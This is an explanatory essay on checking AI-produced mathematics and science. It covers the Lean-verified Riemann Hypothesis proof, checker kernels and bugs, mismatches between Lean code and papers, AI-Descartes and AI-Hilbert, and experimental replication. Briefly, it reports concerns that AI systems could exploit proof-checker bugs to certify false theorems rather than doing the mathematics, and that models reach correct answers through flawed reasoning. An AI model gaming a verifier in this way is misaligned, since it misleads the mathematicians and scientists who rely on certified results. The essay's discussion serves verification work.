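On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another and is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

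Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He did not publish a conventional proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years.

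People had checked a Lean proof of nearly this size before. In September, Anthropic released 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. Mathematicians had accepted a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so they would still have believed the theorem if the check had failed. For the Riemann Hypothesis, however, the Lean code was the only complete proof Alpöge offered.

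On 12 November, a month after OpenAI released a batch of 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, Buzzard published advice on how to interpret such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied four criteria from that post to Alpöge's proof:

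1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof itself is valid.

For the first, the communities relied on `RiemannHypothesis`, a short definition already in Mathlib, Lean's library of formalised mathematics. It means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it a stand-in value there. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

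A number theorist can check this statement in a minute, but it is correct only if `riemannZeta`, the function it refers to, is the zeta function. There is good evidence that it is. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement and the theory behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definitions to make the proof easier. They also used the theory to prove a theorem of Dirichlet's, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. That proof would probably have failed if the definition were wrong.

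The second criterion was easy to meet. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and produced identical export files, each a plain list of the definitions and proof terms.

For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib, states the hypothesis and leaves the proof blank. A program called comparator then checked whether Alpöge's theorem matches that statement. A second program, con-leche, made the same comparison independently, and both found that the statements matched. According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, a pass from comparator guarantees that the theorem is the same, that it uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it. This guarantee depends on certain conditions, such as the proof's code being unable to escape the restricted environment in which comparator runs it. Lean's reference manual recommends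 this level of checking only for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI.

### Which programs checked the proof

In *RH Lean proof* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public record of the checks needed for the fourth criterion. The table shows the status of those checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release.

| Program | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
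| Lean's compiler | All 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's kernel | All 175,187 files | No rejections | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | The whole export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, another independent kernel | The whole export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 files | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 |
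| Lean's kernel | The whole export | Still running | Single thread |

Five of the files contain calculations too long for lean4lean's usual limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with the latest Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof.

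Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. Head Topics reports that he tested whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which is a further check on the definitions.

Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a dishonest author could try to interfere with the check. The export contains nothing that runs, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the programs that checked it. The export is about 62 gigabytes and contains 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations, which con-leche checked at about 7,500 a second. The file that contains only the statements and the parts of Mathlib they need has 51,692 declarations, and people have to judge only the definitions among them.

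The published accounts don't quite agree on when Lean's official kernel finished checking the full export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that according to Sutherland's record, the kernel was still checking it on 22 November. A day earlier, the Lean and Mathlib communities had already listed that kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else's run may have finished first. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since leanchecker had already put every file through the same kernel.

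Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, the company behind the proof. This would be a weakness if nobody else had repeated the work, but according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, dozens of people had compiled the code, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Sutherland published the files with digital fingerprints, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can confirm that they have the same export and run con-leche on it.

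The proof also covers the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for much broader conjectures, which remain open.

None of this settles whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize for a solution. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, the institute can consider awarding the prize only after the proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

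### Bugs in the checkers

A single error in a kernel can let someone prove anything, because every statement follows from a false one. For example, if a bug lets someone prove that 0 = 1, they can multiply both sides by any number to show that the number equals 0. All numbers would then be equal, so every equation could be proved.

Kernels do have such bugs. Lean's developers published an account of one on 1 August 2026. In September the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug to produce a very short "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). That bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code.

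A bug in a proof checker invalidates a proof only if the proof relies on it, and such a proof would also have to pass the other checkers.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. AI systems were also writing larger and larger proofs, so some people worried that a system might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. On 3 December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

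One defence is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Using several checkers protects well against programming mistakes, but not against a flaw in Lean's logic, because they all follow the same rules.

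A formally verified checker deals with both problems. It comes with a proof that it will never accept any file as proof of a false statement.

Breitner first tried a less ambitious checker, which justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It interpreted every Lean expression as a set, and whenever it replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both represented the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then created con-leche, for which a single proof covers every possible input. According to the communities' statement, con-leche and con-ron both have proofs of this kind, which depend only on set theory. Another verified checker, based on lean4lean, has been in progress for years. Breitner mentions rumours that AI has completed its theory, but nobody has published the result.

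Con-leche's guarantee has to assume something like set theory. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is sound has to rest on assumptions from outside that logic. Anyone who rejected the guarantee because they doubted set theory would also have to doubt most of modern mathematics. Anyone relying on the guarantee also has to trust the computer, the compiler that compiled con-leche, and whatever program checked con-leche's own proof.

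Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. A week earlier, Buzzard had mentioned three such retractions, all of OpenAI papers and all because of a sign error. Aaronson thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use bugs in Lean to prove a false statement, but he saw no sign that this had happened and bet that the Riemann proof would stand.

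His observation is encouraging, but it covers a short period, and authors retract a result only when somebody finds the mistake. Even if people had carefully examined 290 certified results and found every one correct, the error rate could still be about 1%. The record is also weak evidence about a paper whose Lean code doesn't contain its main result.

### When the Lean code and the paper differ

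According to Buzzard, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement" and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorem. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that it did. The mismatch is milder in OpenAI's Exponential Time Hypothesis proof, where the Lean version has a weaker running time.

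These are failures of faithfulness. A formalisation is faithful if it means the same as the text it is supposed to represent. It can be unfaithful even when it states the final theorem correctly, because the Lean code may prove that theorem by a different argument from the paper's.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a false proof in Lean, and it returned a valid proof of the same theorem instead. The theorem is that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the claim that neither factor can be negative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1. The model's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

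The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the English proof contains a false factorisation. Someone who saw the English proof with a note that Lean had verified it would believe that factorisation. As Bastounis and colleagues explain, a system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument, because Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem.

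Their main example is much harder. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. It published a paper, along with Lean code that it described as formalising "the results presented in" the paper.

One lemma in the paper concerns a function F that repeats regularly in two directions, and an operation N, which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the function whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r, ignoring signs. The paper and the Lean code then give these bounds, where C and K are constants:

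- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of the result, the paper therefore needs m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code needs m + 5, so the Lean bound is weaker.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers, k, with larger numbers for finer ripples. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives can magnify a wave by about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can magnify it by about another factor of |k|, which leaves about 1/|k|³. The number of waves with |k| close to r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r² over all positive whole numbers r, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing result that requires the waves to shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it has to assume that one more derivative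 of F is bounded.

By this reasoning, the paper's bound also appears correct, and the Lean proof is only less efficient. The Lean code still reaches the final theorem despite the extra derivative.

Bastounis and his co-authors found a larger difference in a bound that involves the fluid's pressure. The Lean version of the bound depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version, and its proof uses a substantially different argument. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for both mismatches. It took just over three minutes for each, but they say checking its findings by hand was slow and delicate.

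They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other because Lean has not checked its reasoning. That seems right. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 bound in other work can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's proof.

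### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

In their example, an author chooses a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every value of n, no number fits the definition of n, and r is undefined too. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

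Lean might not reveal the problem. Mathlib's `sInf` function returns the smallest number in a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the set of exceptions is empty. `sInf` therefore returns 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a true statement about a number that the author failed to define.

It is hard to tell in general whether n exists. For any one value of n, a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one, but if there is no solution it will search for ever. Deciding which will happen is, in general, as hard as the halting problem. Someone with a device that could always decide this could test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first number with no solution. But if every number had a solution, they would go on testing for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even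 with such a device, no program can decide in every case whether n exists. By adding further layers of conditions, they make the question harder still, without limit.

The theorem is much less alarming than it sounds, because it applies to a translator that must give a correct verdict on every possible text, which no human mathematician could do either. In ordinary mathematics, an author who writes "the smallest n such that" is responsible for showing that one exists. Lean can enforce this with `Nat.find`, which does the same job as `sInf` but needs a proof that there is a number to find. If a project requires `Nat.find`, its translator has to pass on the author's proof for the kernel to check, but doesn't have to decide whether n exists.

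The practical difficulties are more serious. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. Each translated statement has to mean the same thing as the original, so a project like this can go wrong in thousands of places, and the kernel can't detect these errors.

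Bastounis and his co-authors warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate every later result that builds on it, which is true of definitions but overstated for theorems. If Mathlib had the wrong definition of a prime number, every theorem about primes would mean something different from what people thought. But a mistranslated theorem is still a true formal statement with a valid proof, and later proofs can use only that formal statement. Its name or English description would mislead readers, but the later proofs would still be valid.

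When only the final statement matters, people have far less to check. Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true has to be satisfied that one short definition and the definitions it depends on are correct. Number theorists had examined these definitions before the proof existed. Alpöge supplied no full proof in English, so there was no written argument that the Lean code could fail to match. A theorem that needs many new definitions is harder to check, because people have to read all of them and may be the first to do so.

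Rubinstein has already released a draft explaining the methods used in the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk. The existing Lean check can show that a readable account of the proof reaches a true conclusion, but somebody will still have to check the steps in between.

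## Deriving proposed laws from accepted theory

A proof that passes Lean's check follows from axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept. Physicists can test a formula in much the same way, by deriving it from laws they already trust, as Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's. They need such a test because many formulas usually fit a small or noisy set of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that only a few of these formulas are compatible with existing theory.

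### Finding candidates by symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the type of formula, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the constants that fit the data best. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the type of formula as well. The user supplies the data and a list of operations, such as +, −, ×, ÷ and √. The program builds formulas from the operations, fits their constants to the data and measures their errors. Many programs then keep the better formulas, change a symbol or swap parts between two of them, and test the results. The user gets a list of formulas ranked by error and length, and must decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

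The general problem is NP-hard, so programs restrict the search, for example by limiting the length of formulas or rejecting any that add a mass to a distance. They do well with plenty of clean data. AI Feynman, a program from 2020, recovered all 100 formulas in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, using 100,000 exact data points for each. But real measurements are often few and inexact. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test on 81 of the formulas, in which AI Feynman recovered 40 using only ten slightly noisy data points for each.

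### AI-Descartes

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, added a theorem prover to symbolic regression. Their system, which appeared in a journal in 2023, works in four steps:

1. Symbolic regression produces candidate formulas from the data.
2. People write the background theory as axioms. For Kepler's third law, these include Newton's law of gravity and the relation between an orbit's period and its angular speed.
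3. The theorem prover tries to derive each candidate from the axioms, or to show that it contradicts them.
4. If a candidate doesn't follow exactly, the system measures how far its predictions are from those the axioms imply.

The fourth step works even if nobody has derived the correct formula, because the axioms already determine the period for any given masses and distance. The prover can therefore put a limit on a candidate formula's error, either at the data points or over the whole range of masses and distances that the data span.

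The table shows some of the candidates for Kepler's third law. Here p is the period, d is the distance between the two bodies, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses, all in rescaled units.

| Data | Candidate for p | Largest error against the data | Largest error against the axioms, at the data points | Largest error against the axioms, over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
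| Solar system and exoplanets | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Solar system and exoplanets | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16% | 11% | Over 55,000% |
| Binary stars | (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% | Prover ran out of time |
| Binary stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | 0.20% |

The third formula has moderate errors on the data but very large ones elsewhere in the same range, which only the last column shows. For binary stars, the true law in these units is √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The last formula is nearly identical to this law, but the odd-looking one above it fits the measurements better, so anyone who ranked the two by fit alone would choose the wrong one.

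The first formula leaves out the masses, but this hardly matters in the solar system, where the Sun has nearly all the mass. To catch such omissions, the AI system widens the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and checks whether the error grows.

The prover could not strictly derive any of the Kepler candidates, because a fitted constant like 0.9967 is never exactly right. The system also failed to recover Einstein's formula for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Its simplest candidate made a clock moving at v metres per second run slow by a fraction of about 5.63 × 10⁻¹⁸v². The prover showed that this stays within 2% of Einstein's formula up to 10⁸ metres per second, a third of the speed of light. At the speed of light, the candidate predicts that the clock runs at about half its normal rate, whereas Einstein's formula predicts that it stops. Data from slow clocks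 could not have revealed the difference, because Einstein's formula is practically a multiple of v² at everyday speeds.

The system did prove a formula in its third problem, which concerns gas molecules sticking to a surface. In Irving Langmuir's theory, the surface has S₀ sites, each of which holds at most one molecule. If q sites are full and the gas has pressure p, molecules arrive at a rate proportional to p(S₀ − q) and leave at a rate proportional to q. When the two rates balance,

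q = S₀Kp/(1 + Kp),

where K depends on the material. From measurements of methane on mica, symbolic regression produced q = p/(0.00927p + 0.0759). The prover replaced the two numbers with unknown constants and showed that some positive values make the formula follow from the theory. (They are 1/S₀ and 1/(S₀K).) The proof therefore covers the form of the law but not the fitted numbers.

For a second material, silicalite with isobutane gas, the prover again derived the one-site formula, even though the formula's error on the data was as high as 51%. Two other candidates, with errors of at most 10% and 14%, had the form that the theory predicts for a surface with two kinds of site, but the prover ran out of time on both. The one-site theory probably doesn't apply to this material. A formula can follow from a theory that doesn't apply, so the checker still has to check how well the formula fits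 the data.

### AI-Hilbert and its certificates

AI-Descartes searches the data for formulas before using the theory. AI-Hilbert, built by Cory-Wright and his co-authors, uses both at once. It searches for the formula with the lowest total of two penalties, one for misfitting the data and one for departing from the axioms. The axioms and the law must be polynomial equations or inequalities, but this restriction lets the system supply a certificate that anyone can check with school algebra.

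A simplified version of the Kepler problem shows how this works. A light planet of mass m circles a star of mass M at distance R, and F is the force on it. Let w be its angular speed and T its period divided by 2π, which keeps π out of the equations. The axioms are

- FR² − GMm = 0 (gravity)
- F − mRw² = 0 (the force needed to stay on the circle)
- wT − 1 = 0 (speed and period)

The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each axiom: T², −R²T² and −mR³(wT + 1). Multiplying out gives

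- FR²T² − GMmT²
- −FR²T² + mR³w²T²
- −mR³w²T² + mR³

When the lines are added, most of the terms cancel, leaving m(R³ − GMT²). Each line is a multiple of an expression that equals zero, so the total is zero. The planet's mass, m, isn't zero, so R³ = GMT², which is Kepler's third law. The force and the angular speed, which astronomers don't measure directly, no longer appear.

A checker doesn't need to know how AI-Hilbert found the multipliers. The system writes each one as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and requires the unwanted terms to cancel, which gives linear equations that computers solve efficiently. To prove inequalities, it also uses squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1.

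The full problem, with two bodies circling a common centre, has five axioms. Its certificate in the 2023 preprint is missing a minus sign in one multiplier, so multiplying it out leaves a term containing the two forces. With the sign restored, everything cancels. A reader can find and fix this mistake in a few minutes without trusting the software or its authors.

Finding a certificate can be far harder than checking it. Cory-Wright and colleagues also derived the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. The search involved 416,392 possible terms and ran on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory. Just writing the problem down took four hours. The resulting certificate has three multipliers and fits on three lines.

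The restriction to polynomials is serious because much of physics uses derivatives and integrals. To derive the speed of a fluid in a pipe, for example, the researchers assumed the speed was a quadratic function of distance from the centre, so that software could compute the derivatives beforehand. They also report that the system could not handle more than 15 variables with multipliers of degree 20 or higher.

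### Missing and contradictory axioms

AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are complete and don't contradict one another. It can't repair a faulty set, but it can be used to compare two. In Einstein's theory, light always travels at the same speed, c. The researchers replaced this with the "Newtonian" assumption that light sent out sideways from a source moving at speed v travels at √(v² + c²). The new axioms were consistent but implied no time dilation, and every formula that regression had found in the clock data disagreed with them, even at the speeds in the data.

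AI-Hilbert can search a single list of axioms that contains both assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every formula would appear to agree perfectly with the theory. The system therefore limits how many axioms a derivation may use and chooses among them by how well the resulting law fits the data. Given six axioms and a limit of five, it dropped the Newtonian one and recovered Einstein's formula in about six seconds. However, the researchers had told it which two axioms were in conflict and that one of them had to be dropped.

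Another test of AI-Hilbert included AI-Descartes's exoplanet formula, √(0.1319d³/m₁), among the Kepler axioms as if it were an established law. The formula ignores the second body's mass, so it is badly wrong for binary stars. Using data on such stars, AI-Hilbert left out the false axiom and derived the correct law from the other five.

If axioms are missing, AI-Hilbert returns the part of the formula that it can't derive, which may help a scientist work out what else to assume. More data can also make up for missing theory. With all five axioms, the system needed no data to derive Kepler's law. Without the axiom that defines the centre of mass, it needed 46 data points, and with no axioms it needed 71. These data came from a simulation without measurement error, so the system would probably need more data points if they came from real observations.

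### Language models and remembered formulas

The researchers tested both systems on famous laws, which was reasonable because neither system had been trained on physics textbooks. Language models have been, so they may reproduce the answer from their training data instead of deriving it. In their review of AI-driven discovery, Cornelio and colleagues describe this as a major problem with existing benchmarks and add that a model's success can depend on the notation in the question.

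LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, is designed to keep language models from answering from memory. Some of its 239 problems rearrange a known formula into an unfamiliar form, for example by asking for a different variable. Others add invented terms to a familiar equation. The best system in the original tests recovered 31.5% of the formulas, but it used language models that are now badly out of date, so the test's design is more useful than the score.

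Language models have also become better at derivation. Cornelio and her co-authors made up a small set of axioms with no physical meaning, so that no model could have seen the answer. GPT-4 answered incorrectly, while GPT-5 found the correct formula and derived it correctly, though this was a single easy problem. The review also warns that models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, so anyone who relies on a derivation has to check its steps as well as its result.

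### A formula for gluons

Some of the most convincing checks are possible when a new formula rests on well-established theory. In February 2026, physicists from several universities and OpenAI released the paper *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate how likely a particular collision or decay is, and "tree" means the simplest level of approximation. A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether it spins with or against its direction of motion.

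Physicists generally assumed that tree amplitudes with exactly one minus gluon were zero. The paper shows that the usual argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Theorists use both as mathematical tools, but the alignment can't happen to real particles in ordinary spacetime.

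The human authors worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, which gave very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2, run internally at OpenAI, then produced a proof in about 12 hours.

A pattern in the first few cases is weak evidence of a general rule. If someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the lines cut the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. For six points the maximum is 31, although continued doubling would give 32.

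A recursion relation, which gives each case in terms of smaller ones, provides a much stronger test. The sums 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are 1, 4 and 9, which suggests that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The nth sum is the previous one plus 2n − 1. If the previous sum was (n − 1)², the nth is (n − 1)² + 2n − 1, which is n². The guess is therefore right for every n, regardless of who or what came up with it.

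For gluons, the corresponding rule is the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from results for smaller groups. The paper shows that the conjectured formula satisfies this recursion. Physicists used the same approach long before AI. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a simple formula for amplitudes with two minus gluons in 1986, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it with their recursion in 1988.

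The paper also checks the formula in the limit where one gluon's energy falls towards zero. Steven Weinberg's soft theorem requires the amplitude in this limit to approach the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. This is a weaker test, since a wrong formula could behave correctly in the limit and fail elsewhere, but it can help catch mistakes in the longer calculation.

Together these checks give good reason to believe that the formula follows from the standard theory of gluons. They don't test that theory, and no collider could test this formula directly.

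### Approving each assumption

Outside well-developed areas of physics, there may be no ready-made list of axioms. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose that an AI agent should write the list and a person should approve or reject each item. The agent then derives its answer from the approved assumptions in Lean. If it needs more assumptions, it sends them back to the person along with the conclusion. The person does not have to read the derivation.

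In November 2026 they reported trying this on four small problems, each with two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each final proof had 115 to 428 lines, of which a person had to read 16 to 97. The reviewer went through one to six rounds of approval for each proof.

One problem concerns a box of 50 black and white balls. Someone has drawn ten, all black, without putting them back. In similar boxes, 75% of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents calculated that the next ball has a 313 in 384 chance of being black, or about 82%.

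To get this answer, they had to assume a particular bell-like distribution for the number of black balls in a box, which the stated facts don't require. Suppose that out of every 16 boxes, 11 have 40 black balls, four have 35 and one has 20. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but the chance that the next ball is black is only about 74%. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, so the reviewer has to judge which distribution is more realistic.

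The other problems show how much can depend on such choices. Asked how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90°C to 60°C, one agent ignored the heat stored in the mug and calculated about 22 minutes. The other included it, made different assumptions about the cup, and got 30 to 32 minutes. For the number of fish in an unstudied lake, one agent's main estimate was about 5,900. The other's was about 3,400, and the upper limit of its range was 4,399. Medvedev and colleagues count all these answers as correct, which makes sense only if "correct" means "following from the approved assumptions".

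The proposal makes checking easier than it is with an unstructured argument and shows the reviewer where to look. But reading 30 lines of assumptions may take more thought than reading 300 lines of algebra, and the reviewer needs to know Lean as well as the subject. The four trials didn't measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption. A reviewer may also fail to notice that the Lean version of an assumption differs from its English description.

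### When accepted theory is wrong

Derivation can't make a law more certain than the axioms behind it. One of AI-Hilbert's own examples shows this clearly. Suppose that A, B and C can each be only +1 or −1. At least two of them must then be equal, so

P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1,

where P stands for probability. AI-Hilbert derives this from the basic rules of probability, with a certificate showing that the left-hand side equals 1 plus twice the probability that all three are equal. The derivation is correct, but experiments on quantum particles break the rule. In the standard textbook case, each probability is 1/4 and the total is only 3/4. The experimenters measure just two of the three quantities on any one pair of particles, and the derivation assumes that the third has a definite value anyway. No amount of checking the algebra would have revealed that this assumption fails.

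A system that favours formulas close to accepted theory will also tend to reject a discovery that overturns that theory. Given Newton's axioms in 1915, AI-Descartes would have counted Einstein's correct prediction for Mercury's orbit as an error of 43 arcseconds a century. A formula that fits the data but doesn't follow from the axioms may be a fluke or the first sign that the axioms are wrong, and the theorem prover can't determine which. So scientists should treat a failed derivation as a reason to collect more data, especially if the formula fits well.

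In many fields, scientists have no agreed axioms from which to start a derivation. Cornelio and colleagues note in their review that even physics lacks a single consistent set, since quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity conflict. Biologists rely less on exact laws than physicists do, and more on experiments.

Derivation can still help test a theory that replaces the old axioms, because the new theory should reproduce the old laws wherever they worked. Einstein's equations give Newton's law of gravity when gravity is weak and speeds are low, and anyone who knows the mathematics can check this. A proposed theory that failed such a test would contradict centuries of accurate observations. A theory that passes has only matched the old one, so to choose between them scientists need observations for which the two predict different results.

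## Experiments and reanalysis

Most claims about nature don't follow from laws that scientists already accept, so somebody has to test them with an experiment. Testing a claim usually takes much longer than producing it, and people can misread the results of even a well-run experiment. Some of the most useful checks therefore happen before the experiment, when they take little effort, or afterwards, when other scientists reanalyse the data.

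### From a claim to an experiment

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers switched on certain neurons in mice. The mice cooled down, and their brains suffered less damage from an injury. The cooling may have protected their brains, or the neurons may have done so in some other way, with the cooling as a side effect.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared three groups of mice: six controls, six that cooled after their neurons were switched on, and five whose neurons were also switched on but that were kept warm. If the cold was responsible, the warm mice should get no benefit. Only the mice that cooled had significantly smaller injuries than the controls. Without the warm group, the result would have fitted both explanations equally well.

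Anyone who wants to test an AI system's claim has to turn it into a specific prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, "Cooling is good for the brain" is too vague to test, but it can be turned into "Cooled mice will have less damaged tissue after a week than mice we keep warm."

Researchers should also decide how they will analyse the results before they see them. If they measure 20 unrelated things and apply the usual 5% threshold to each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if there are no real effects. Publishing the plan in advance (preregistration) makes it harder to pick out that one measurement later. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes preregistering all AI-generated hypotheses in a central repository. This would also let people see how many hypotheses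 a system had proposed for each one that worked.

If an AI system proposes many hypotheses and few are true, most of those that pass a test may be false. Replication can remove most of the false ones. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and each true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing and each false one a 5% chance. About 40 true hypotheses and 48 false ones will pass. If other laboratories repeat those 88 experiments with new samples, about 32 true hypotheses and two false ones will pass again. Replication works this well only if the laboratories don't share a source of error, such as the same contaminated chemical.

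### Cheaper checks

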